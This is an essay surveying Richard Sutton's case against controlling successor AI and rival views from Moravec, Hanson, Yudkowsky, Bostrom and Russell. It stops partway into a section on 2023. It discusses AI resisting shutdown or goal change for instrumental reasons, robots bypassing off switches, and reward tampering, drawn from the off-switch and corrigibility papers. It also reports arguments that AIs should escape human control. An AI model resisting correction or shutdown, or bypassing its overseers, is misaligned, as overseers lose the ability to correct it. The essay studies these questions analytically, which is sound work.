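# Richard Sutton's case against controlling successor AI, and its limits

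## Before 2015: should intelligent machines be heirs, law-abiding neighbours or servants?

Richard Sutton is an American-born Canadian computer scientist who has argued, in talks and interviews from 2015 to 2026, that people should not insist on controlling the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that may come after them. He wants humans to share power and cooperate with such systems. His claim is called the non-control principle here, which is a descriptive label and not a quotation. A successor is an AI, or a human with technological augmentation, that gains the leading power humans now hold. Since the 1980s, roboticists, economists and philosophers have disagreed over whether intelligent machines should be seen as heirs, as neighbours under a common law or as servants, and many of the arguments for and against Sutton's view originated in that dispute.

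### Sutton and reinforcement learning

Sutton studied psychology at Stanford, then earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1984. He and his supervisor there, Andrew Barto, developed much of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In 1998 they published what became the field's standard textbook, and they received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Sutton joined the University of Alberta in 2003 and helped lead an Edmonton laboratory of DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, from 2017 until the laboratory closed in 2023. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*, he described himself in 2023 as having always been "somewhat out of favour", and did not seem to mind. In an undated University of Alberta profile from about 2017, he called AI "the natural continuation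 of what humans are" and attributed the fear of it to a long-standing human fear of newcomers.

A household cleaning robot illustrates how reinforcement learning works. The robot, called the agent, senses its location and battery level and picks an action. After each action it receives a number, the reward, which might be +1 for cleaning a patch of dirt, −10 for a collision and −50 for running out of battery. The reward function, written in this case by the designer, is the rule that produces these numbers. The robot has to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, not just at the next step. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its value function estimates how much reward it can expect from a given situation onwards. Being in a far corner with a nearly empty battery has a low value, even though the robot has not yet received a negative reward there.

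Temporal difference learning, the main contribution of Sutton and Barto, improves those estimates without waiting for the job to end. Suppose the robot expects 5 points from the hallway onwards. It then collects 1 point while moving into the kitchen, from which it expects 6 more. The hallway now looks to be worth 1 + 6 = 7, so the robot raises its old estimate by some fraction of the difference of 2. (Most versions also count later rewards for slightly less than earlier ones.) Over many such steps, the effect of a collision spreads back to the estimates for situations that tend to come before it.

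"Value" here means a forecast of reward. The learning process does not determine whether the reward function is worth serving, which is a question about values in the ordinary sense. Designers can also get the reward function wrong, and the robot may then score well in ways they did not want. Researchers call this specification gaming.

### Four things called control

Writers on AI use "control" in many senses. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects more than thirty definitions of the AI control problem and its near-synonyms, ranging from building machines that "will not do nasty things" to keeping them strictly under human command. It also reports that control methods are commonly divided into those that limit what a system can do, such as confinement or an off switch, and those that shape its goals.

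Understanding Sutton's argument requires a finer division. Someone can choose an agent's final goals, as the cleaning robot's designer does by writing its reward function. Someone can have the power to correct or stop the agent regardless of its goals, as the owner does with the off switch. Someone can watch it, for example by reading the log of where it has been. And the household can hold it to rules that bind everyone who lives there, such as no noise after ten at night. Watching and common rules make up oversight, which a society can have without the other two. Police and courts watch people and hold them to the law, but nobody chooses people's goals for them. The division is not exact, since a court can stop people by locking them up, but it does so for breaking a rule that also binds the judge.

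The non-control principle rules out choosing a successor's goals and much of the power to correct or stop one. It is less clear whether Sutton also objects to monitoring successors or to holding them to laws shared with humans, and only his own words can settle that. He argues that people should not control successors, whereas Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and someone could accept either claim without the other.

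### Heirs, and servants too

The best-known statement of the idea that machines are humanity's heirs is in *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He described a future in which "the tide of cultural change" has swept the human race away and its own artificial offspring have taken its place. Moravec based this on an evolutionary argument. Genes once carried almost everything that made a human being, but people now also depend on a growing stock of knowledge held outside the genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Biological humans are still needed to keep that stock going. Moravec argued that human DNA "will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves.

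Moravec answered the obvious objection, that people alive today lose by this, by saying that they can join in. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, imagines an operation in which a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program to do the same work as that tissue. The patient uses a button to switch between the two until the program feels no different. The surgeon then removes the tissue and repeats the process on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. Moravec did not expect the resulting person to stay the same for long. He thought a mind running a thousand times faster would start by delaying its own boredom beyond anything found in "even the most extreme intellectuals", and would eventually trade so many memories with others that most of what it remembered had happened to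 somebody else.

The robots in the same article work in factories first and reach some households later, and people decide what the robots like. The robots learn from "success" and "trouble" signals, and come to avoid both the steps that cause trouble and the earlier steps that lead to them, which is effectively reinforcement learning. An owner could stop a robot from vacuuming a room in use by saying "bad!" a few times. A designer could make a robot kind by having it receive a trouble signal whenever it detected distress in someone else. A decade later Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, wrote that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values" and that people could therefore see them as children of their minds. If the machines share human values because people trained them to, a good succession depends on somebody having chosen the training well, at least at the start.

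Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also described intelligent machines as family. Minsky (1994) answered the question in his title, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, with "Yes, but they will be our children." He saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them". He also asked what these mind-children should know, how many of them people should produce and who should decide their attributes, but he left these questions open. Parents do not choose ordinary children's attributes in advance, so the comparison gives little guidance on how to design the machines, which is where people have the most influence.

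Moravec saw intelligent machines as heirs, but he also wanted them controlled. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he thought people should have few qualms about keeping even very superior machines on Earth in "disenfranchised bondage". He reasoned that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because it goes against the human's inherited motives, whereas a designer can build a robot to enjoy the role. Sutton, who from 2015 compared the control of AI with slavery, draws nearly the opposite moral. Moravec expected that by about 2050 fully automated companies would do the work and human voters would tax them to pay for everyone's lifelong retirement. Each company's motivation would have something like the whole of corporate law built in, with human rights and anti-trust provisions, and "police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to suppress rogues. His plan includes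 chosen goals, common law, surveillance and forced dissolution.

Moravec used the name "Exes" for two kinds of beings that become free in space. Some start as companies that fail and leave their asteroid research stations with no owner. Others are people who give up legal standing as humans, and the right to live on Earth, in return for an unlimited robot body. No law binds the former humans, and the laws inside the former companies fade as the machines redesign themselves. Moravec expected most Exes to behave decently anyway, because a being that lives indefinitely among others with perfect memories needs a good reputation to get anyone to deal with it. But this would protect only those with something to trade, since he also expected the neighbours to eat any entity that failed to keep up. He thought this might be the routine fate of humans who left Earth too late.

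Moravec did not claim much for the arrangements on Earth either. The journalist Charles Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules for dealing with robots that had broken the first set, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and said that everything would depend on how people crafted the machines and their laws. *Superhumanism*, Platt's profile based on the interview, also records some readers' hostile reactions to *Mind Children*. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought it as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific".

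### Law or values

The economist Robin Hanson asked what makes any stranger a tolerable neighbour, rather than comparing robots to family. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) reported that his students wanted future robots to be weak, short-lived and without independent values. Some two dozen experts at a workshop were happy with powerful robots, but most thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked what matters most. He argued that people who have to emigrate look for a country where their skills are in demand, good things are cheap and they need not fear for life or property. They don't look for one where people are short, stupid and sickly, or choose by how the locals answer surveys about their values.

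Hanson applied this in two stages. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be as able as possible, because able partners are worth more. If the robots get what they want mainly by trade, it hardly matters what they want. Later, when humans have few skills left to sell, they are more like people choosing where to retire. They then need only that the robots respect property rights, and in a very rich economy even a small holding would keep them in comfort. Hanson added the condition that the robots should keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves. Presumably his reasoning was that robots who rely on property law with each other cannot easily suspend it for humans without weakening their own claims.

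Hanson did allow values some importance, since newcomers with a vote might overturn the law and very unhappy ones might revolt. These exceptions look small for immigrants but much larger for newcomers who outclass the natives at everything.

One reader replied beneath the post that if builders can make robots value obedience to the law, there is no reason to avoid giving them other values too. That seems right, and it shows that the argument needs to explain why robots would obey the law. Either the builders give them that value, in which case somebody has chosen a goal after all, or the robots obey only as long as doing so benefits them.

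The post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considered how long obeying the law might stay in such an AI's interest by looking at people who lack empathy. They cheat more than others but are almost as safe to live beside, and a society where cheating is common can tighten its rules and monitoring. The harder case is a majority that organises to deny some minority the law's protection. Moral repulsion keeps some people from joining such campaigns, but uncaring agents would not feel it. The author guessed that the absence of repulsion would make things a bit worse but explains little of how such campaigns work. On that view, human retirees would be roughly as vulnerable as any other rich and defenceless minority.

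Hanson asked whether humans would be safe and prosperous, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had written at length for the same blog, asked whether the future would be worth anything. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argued that the future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it inherited human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them.

Yudkowsky argued by imagining minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that didn't value having feelings about something real would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that had every value except that of conscious experience would keep making discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though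 Yudkowsky said he was unsure whether this last case is possible.

Many readers find this provincial. Yudkowsky replied that he too would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and purposes he could not begin to understand. But he argued that anyone who pictures such a galaxy already assumes that its beings are conscious, learn, choose and do not repeat themselves for ever, and that these are human preferences too familiar to notice. A machine that only maximises the number of paperclips would share none of them. He wrote "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes" because he thought good things come about when an agent that values them acts to bring them about.

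Yudkowsky's argument is the most direct of the older challenges to the non-control principle, but its target is narrower than the steering-wheel image suggests. He required the future's goals to derive from human ones, but he did not require humans to keep the power to switch AIs off, so a civilisation of free AIs with human-derived values would meet his standard. He and Moravec both want AIs to inherit human values, but they disagree about whether this will happen without very careful work.

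The thought experiments also don't fully support the thesis. In each, one mind controls the whole future, and it is unclear what would happen to value if many agents with different gaps in their values had to tolerate one another. Yudkowsky himself said that the full defence was in about three quarters of his earlier posts. Moravec's transferred minds are an awkward case because they descend from humans as directly as anything could, yet almost the first thing they do is make themselves less prone to boredom.

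Hanson returned to the subject sixteen years later, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objected that the book's core argument would also condemn human descendants. As he paraphrased it, the way a mind was trained or evolved reveals little about what it will want later, and happy or valuable minds are rare, so future AIs will want strange things, embody little value and kill whatever is weaker. Hanson argued that training and selection will change human descendants too, so the same reasoning implies that they would turn out joyless and murderous and that people ought to prevent them as well. He answered the objections that AI may change faster and that human desires are less pliable by arguing that culture also changes values quickly and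 makes people very pliable.

An unsigned comment under the post makes the natural reply that most ways of banging iron together do not produce an engine, but engineers can still change a car's design without wrecking it because they know what an engine is for. Similarly, beings who care about joy can pass it on deliberately. This reply works against blind change, but it works less well against Hanson's example of cultural change, which nobody designs either and which people have often come through with much that they value intact. It is unclear how far that history applies to minds that do not start from a human brain.

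### Why an uncontrolled successor looks dangerous

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the worry in general terms in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One of the two theses he defended there, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis is hard to deny on that definition, because an excellent planner can plan to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom granted, for the sake of argument, that there may be moral truths which move any fully rational being that grasps them, but a machine could still plan superbly without being rational in that fuller sense.

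The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more digits if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even though it places no value on its own survival. It will also calculate more if it keeps the same goal, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. It has reasons to seek more hardware and energy, better technology and greater intelligence too. Its reasons to avoid shutdown and protect its goal conflict with people's power to stop or correct it.

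Together the theses give a short argument:

1. A successor's intelligence is no assurance that it cares about people, because high intelligence can serve almost any goal.
2. Whatever the goal is, more resources and less interference will usually help. People occupy resources, and people can interfere.
3. A successor far more powerful than humans risks little by taking the resources and removing the interference. Unless its goals happen to give human welfare some weight, it has a reason to harm people and no comparable reason not to.

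Bostrom's argument doesn't require the machine to be malicious. It also bears on the hope that machines will behave well because doing so benefits them. Bostrom allowed that people might arrange things so that a machine built to calculate digits of pi could calculate the most by promoting human welfare. But if the machine later expected to calculate more by destroying the human species, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had not changed.

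The argument has weaknesses. Orthogonality is a thesis about what is possible, so it doesn't show what is likely. Bostrom added that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, is probably easier to build than one with humanlike values, but that is a guess about engineering and needs its own support. He also listed inheritance as one way to predict a machine's motives. A faithful copy of a human brain might keep human motives, as Moravec's patients do, if nothing corrupts them during copying or later enhancement.

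The philosopher Nicholas Agar thought Bostrom had conflated the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with the goal of sending humanity extinct with the claim that people could do little about such a superintelligence. Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, accepted the second claim but denied that Bostrom's thought experiments support the first. He expected machines to acquire agency, the ability to form plans about the world and carry them out, only gradually. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as an answer but could not plan a trip there. Agar thought gradual progress would make the first capable agents likely to be friendly. His distinction between the two claims is a good one, but his conclusion depends heavily on agency developing gradually. His argument also does not support the non-control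 principle, because he expected people to solve the control problem.

Bostrom's own caveat about rivals is more useful to Sutton's side. The extreme cases of resource-seeking in his paper involve a singleton, an agent with no serious competitor. Among agents of similar power, he wrote, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understood. For example, an agent that others cannot trust will miss out on good bargains. If it can rewrite its own goals and let others inspect the result, it may have a selfish reason to make keeping its promises a final goal, and it would then keep them even when breaking them would benefit it more. This might help Hanson's case, since respect for law would then depend on more than convenience. But an agent has a selfish reason to adopt this goal only when it deals with others whose trust is valuable to it, and humans facing a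 far more capable successor may not have much to offer it.

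## 2015: the argument from slavery and the proposal to share power

Sutton presented an early version of his case in 2015 in *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Most of the slides are about how and when people might build AI as intelligent as themselves. The last part is about sharing power, which he called the hard problem.

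Sutton first asked how people can avoid turning AIs into slaves and themselves into slave masters. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop "if not for coercion, force, chains". He thought slavery was wrong, made adversaries of the people involved, and did not work in the long run. He told his audience that many of them were trying to make it work anyway, and warned, "If we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries."

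His alternative was to accept that AIs "will not all be under our control". He expected them to compete and cooperate with people much as people do with one another, though with greater differences in kind and power. People would need social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make sure this worked out well, and "conventional humans" would inevitably become less important. Sutton ended by saying that people should lose their sense of entitlement and include AIs in their circle of empathy.

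Sutton's call for legal and political mechanisms suggests that, in 2015 at least, his non-control principle did not rule out all oversight. He gave up on keeping all AIs under human command, but he still wanted common rules of some kind. However, he named no particular mechanism and did not explain who would enforce one against beings he expected to be much more powerful than present-day humans. Hanson's proposal to rely on property law has the same gap. Both of Sutton's steps require humans to change their attitude without requiring anything of the AIs.

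### The argument in steps

The slides are notes for a talk, so a reader has to supply some of the reasoning. One way to set it out is:

1. A slave is someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody coerced them.
2. Keeping superintelligent AIs under human control means making them work against their will.
3. Slavery is wrong.
4. Slavery makes the slave an adversary, so superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries.
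5. In the long run, people cannot hold such adversaries down.
6. People cannot stop one another from building superintelligent AIs either.
7. People should therefore share power with these AIs and not try to control them.

Sutton stated most of this outright, including his view that AI offers too much value to too many independent actors for anyone to forbid it. But the slides do not state the second premise, that control means coercion, and without it the argument does not apply to AI control.

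The moral part of the argument, unlike the practical part, requires AIs to be beings whose interests count, because otherwise forcing them to work would not wrong them. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) proposed three necessary conditions for being a person: agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness, which includes the ability to examine and change one's own goals. Ward found the evidence on the language models of the time inconclusive, but argued that if AI systems are persons, trying to control and align them "may be ethically untenable".

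The practical part of the argument does not require AIs to be persons. Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi would have a reason to resist shutdown whether or not its interests count. But the example is also a problem for Sutton's argument, because the machine competes with people for hardware and energy even if nobody has ever coerced it. Setting it free would not end that competition. Sharing power turns an adversary into a partner only if coercion was the main cause of the hostility. That is plausible for human slaves, who mostly wanted the things that free people want, but much less clear for a mind with unfamiliar goals.

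Ward does give Sutton some support. An AI that can reflect on how it got its goals might see heavy-handed control as a specific reason to reject the goals people gave it, and Ward adds that unjust repression often leads to revolution. Sutton offered no evidence that slavery fails in the long run, and slave-holding societies have lasted for centuries. But the masters in those societies were no less intelligent than their slaves and were usually better armed, so this history gives little reason to think people could control a far more capable AI by force.

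### Servants who want to serve

Sutton's definition covers only work done against the worker's will, so it does not apply to an AI that wants to do what people ask. Moravec had already suggested building robots to enjoy their role. Petersen (2007), a philosopher at Niagara University, defended the idea at length in *The ethics of robot servitude*. He used almost the same test as Sutton, that a slave has to be working against their will. He accepted that a robot with human-level intelligence could be a person and that enslaving it would be wrong, but argued that people may still build robots that want, from the moment they exist, to do jobs that humans dislike. One of his examples is a robot that finds the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as an orgasm is for humans. This desire seems arbitrary, but so do some human tastes, such as the taste for tea.

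The usual objection is that the same reasoning would let scientists engineer humans who love drudgery, like the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen agreed that this seems wrong, but he could not find an explanation that clearly made building the robots wrong too. It may be wrong because it diverts humans from their natural way of living, but robots have no natural way of living. It may be wrong because it gives someone a worse life than they would otherwise have had, but the laundry robot would not otherwise have existed. On Kant's view, if the robot can choose its own ends, then doing laundry is one of them, and if it cannot, people wrong it no more than they wrong a washing machine. Petersen conceded that the question then depends on whether it is acceptable to add contented but limited lives to the world, and that population ethics has no good answer to that.

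Petersen allowed people to choose a robot servant's first goals, but his conditions would remove most of their power to correct or stop it afterwards. He thought it plainly wrong to rewrite the desires of a person who already exists, and he doubted that anyone could own a robot of this kind. If a robot reasoned its way out of wanting to do laundry, forcing it to carry on would be slavery, and switching off a robot that nobody needed any more would raise the same questions as euthanasia. A designer who got the goals wrong could do little except try to persuade the robot to change.

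Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, also objected to the choice of goals. They imagined Robo-Jeeves, a butler with human-level abilities that would gladly burn off its legs to make its owner smile and that agrees with whatever political views the owner holds. Robo-Jeeves may be perfectly happy, but it does not recognise that it deserves as much consideration as its owner, and Schwitzgebel and Garza blamed its designers for this lack of self-respect. Its desires also depend on its owner's, so if the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Robo-Jeeves must have the same circular preferences.

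Schwitzgebel and Garza also thought it matters how a being comes by its desires. They imagined Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers gave it an overwhelming wish to dive into the Sun for the sake of science. It sets off as soon as it wakes. Second Probe makes the same dive for the same reasons, but only after a childhood, an education and time to consider other lives. They argued that Second Probe's choice is more fully its own, and concluded that designers should give any AI with a human-like capacity for reflection a real opportunity to explore and change its values. They admitted that such an AI might be less useful than one with fixed values and might pose "substantially more risk to human existence". They also accepted that it might be wise never to build one.

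In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024), a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, imagined AI servants that nobody coerces. They are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never do anything immoral and could leave at any time. He argued that creating them would still impair their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves. Such a servant wants to vacuum because a person wants a clean room, and wants to drive because a person wants to be somewhere else. Bales compared it with a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, but even she keeps some desires of her own. The AI has only the desires its makers gave it because they were useful to them, so it has no other desires that might lead it to give those up.

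Bales also answered the point that the servant would otherwise not exist. He argued that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. For example, it can be wrong for a husband to switch his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room, even if the change does her no harm. And a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery act wrongly even if the child's life is better than no life.

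Bales acknowledged that his argument assumes a person's autonomy depends partly on their history and relations with others, which some philosophers dispute. The argument applies to AIs whose only desires concern service, and he allowed that an AI with a wider range of desires might serve people to some extent and remain autonomous. He also worried that he might be projecting human needs onto AIs, though he doubted that he was.

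These objections to willing servitude do not repair Sutton's argument, because the wrong they identify involves no coercion. His claim that slaves are dangerous relies on a definition of slavery that excludes willing servants. He could widen the definition to include them, much as Schwitzgebel (2025) does in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, which calls Klara, the devoted robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, "a slave so deeply chained that she could not even desire freedom". But a servant who does not desire freedom is not an adversary, and so is not dangerous. Sutton presented slavery as both wrong and unworkable, but for willing servants he could argue only that it is wrong.

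Schwitzgebel takes seriously the danger that AI might cause human extinction, but still holds that AI persons must have the liberty to rebel. He expects classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, to disagree, since a world full of delighted AI servants would contain a great deal of pleasure. In his view, treating AIs properly may make humans less safe. Sutton's slides suggest the more comfortable view that it would make humans safer.

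The philosopher Pruss (2026) drew on Kant for an argument that poses a problem for both defenders of servitude and Sutton. People make artefacts to serve their own purposes, and making a person to serve a purpose treats that person as a mere means. Pruss thought this was true even if the purpose is for the AI to live freely. The AI's designers would also be controlling it by deciding its basic purposes in life. If he is right, creating a free successor is wrong too, and people should not build AI persons at all. Sutton's view that nobody can prevent such AI does not answer this argument, because an act can be wrong even if somebody is bound to do it.

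Sutton has a better reply, which is that people may try to make willing servants and fail. He predicted that AI would come from what he called meta-design, in which people design only general principles and leave computation and data to determine the rest. That method gives designers little direct influence over what the system ends up wanting. Bales noted that machine learning might also change the desires of an AI that already exists. If so, training would rewrite desires in the way Petersen condemned. Control might then require coercion in practice, though not in principle.

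### A machine with a reason to defer

A group at the University of California, Berkeley looked for a way to keep the power to stop a machine without having to force it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human but which is unsure what that is. The robot is considering some action. Let U be the worth of the action to the human, which is negative if the action would do harm. The robot has three options:

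- It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose first that the human always decides correctly. She allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average. If E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks U might be, then:

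E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is what the robot expects from waiting, and the right side is what it expects from the better of its other two options. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's decision gives the robot information about U, and there is no penalty for waiting for it.

For example, suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action in the bad case. The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone, without being forced to.

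Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e. This falls below 0 once e passes about 0.43, and the robot then does better to switch itself off. A robot that is more confident in its action tolerates fewer mistakes, and its next-best option is to bypass the human:

| Probability that U is +10 | Worth of acting at once | Worth of waiting | Waiting stops being best when e passes | What the robot then does |
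|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 | Bypasses the human |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 | Bypasses the human |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general formula. They assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human allows the action with probability π(U). The advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option is:

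Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how steeply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its worth, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more if the robot is very unsure and the human is a good judge, and less if the robot already expects the action to be very good or very bad. The paper's standard model of human error also makes waiting look better than a fixed error rate would, because it assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake.

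Sometimes the robot ought not to defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. The example is less reassuring if adults are in the toddler's position, because a successor far more capable than humans might judge their decisions in much the same way and bypass them for what it took to be their own good.

Designers cannot avoid this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because needless doubt makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The game also takes place only once, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide.

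This robot is not a slave on Sutton's definition, because shutdown does not go against anything it wants. It would be close to the extreme case of servitude on Bales's account, because all its aims derive from what a human wants. The two judgements are compatible. People have a form of control over the robot without coercion, but Bales's objection applies if the robot is a person, and only then is that control morally objectionable.

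### When the robot is wrong about people

An AI is corrigible, in a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes from earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues, if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". People most need this from an AI that has something wrong with it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that the off-switch result can fail in exactly that situation. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward function without being told what it is.)

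Suppose that in the example above U really is −20 with probability 0.4, but a programming error has made the robot certain that it is +10. The robot expects 10 from acting at once and 10 × (1 − e) from waiting, so it will bypass the switch if there is any chance of human error. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake.

In Carey's own example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human values. Only the human knows which. One time in ten, a sign error makes the robot treat the risky action as worth either 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain and still learns from the human's orders, but it now rates the risky action higher in both cases, so it takes that action even when told to shut down. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5% of the time, an average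 loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points the game can yield at best.

Carey then tested some repairs. If the robot has no choice about obeying the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This scores an average of 0.9 points, but a faulty robot will bypass the switch if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes robots without faults shut down too. Designers can instead make the robot value shutdown exactly as much as carrying on, but then the smallest advantage from avoiding the switch, such as another use for its parts, will lead the robot to avoid it. Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He urged researchers to consider designs that depend on one small verified component rather than a flawless model of human values.

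*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives two later results on the same weakness. In this game, the human signals a preference and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate her values from that signal. The paper proves that the robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

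*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, in its setting, an agent that simply maximises expected reward has a strong reason to tamper with its rewards and none to accept shutdown. The agent earns nothing once it is shut down, but by tampering it can collect more than twice the highest normal reward at every later step. Some catastrophes also earn a positive reward, because the reward function fails to reflect how bad they are. The result supports Sutton's expectation that powerful AIs would resist control, if they are reward maximisers of this kind, but it is also a reason not to build them that way.

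### Russell's case for human control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the off-switch paper, built a general case for human control on the same idea. His *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* proposed three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it is uncertain at first what those values are, and it learns about them from people's choices. It has no built-in goal of protecting itself.

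Russell considered the suggestion that people should let AIs choose their own goals. He replied that a machine needs criteria for choosing, that those criteria are in effect goals too, and that people would still have to make sure a machine following them acts in ways that are good for humans. "We need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel," he wrote. Sutton's 2015 slides contain no answer to this, because they do not cover where the goals of uncontrolled AIs would come from.

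Russell also dismissed the hope that humans and AIs will work together, arguing that "value misalignment precludes teamwork". That is too strong. People with different values often work together when each gains from it, and Hanson's case for trading with robots depends on this. Russell's objection is more convincing when one side has little need of the other.

In Russell's view, ordinary reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped to create, does not solve the problem. If a person hands out the rewards, the machine can score best by manipulating that person into always giving the maximum. Russell suggested that the machine should instead treat a reward as evidence of what the person wants, so that it has nothing to gain from corrupting that evidence.

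He acknowledged that people's values are hard to learn. Their actions are an unreliable guide, since the loser of a chess game did not want to lose. People also disagree with one another, and some are evil. Machines can, however, learn from an enormous written and filmed record of human behaviour. This should help them understand human values, but it may also weaken their reason to defer, because a machine that can learn what people want this way has less need to wait for a human's decision.

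In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell asked how people could keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves, and answered, "Obviously, we can't." He concluded that people must work out in advance what problem to give the machines, so that people will be happy with the result however well the machines solve it. Sutton would agree that people can't keep power forever, but he concluded that they must learn to live with AIs they do not control.

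Russell said that his approach was still some distance from replacing commercial chatbots, though researchers had built an assistant that works out what a player of the video game *Minecraft* is trying to make and helps with it. He expected many machines serving many people to cooperate and not get in each other's way, but nobody had proved that they would.

He also proposed red lines that no AI may cross, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to prove beforehand that their systems will stay within these limits, with an off switch as a backup. A society could apply such rules even to AIs whose goals nobody had chosen, and the rules may be an example of the legal mechanisms Sutton asked for. Sutton would find the off switch harder to accept if only humans held it.

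## 2023: AI as citizens and as successors

In 2015 Sutton called for legal and political mechanisms for living with AIs that people do not control, but he did not describe any. Two talks he gave in 2023 make the relationship he had in mind somewhat clearer. In Toronto he suggested that people might treat some AIs as citizens, and in Shanghai he described AIs as humanity's successors. These ideas conflict because citizens live under laws that somebody can enforce, and a successor might be too powerful for anyone to enforce a law against it.

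### Whose values, and who decides?

Sutton gave the Toronto talk at the 2023 conference of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society. According to the institute's account of the session, Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he questioned the common view that an AI's goals should always match human goals. He thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best, and he asked who should have the authority to define them.

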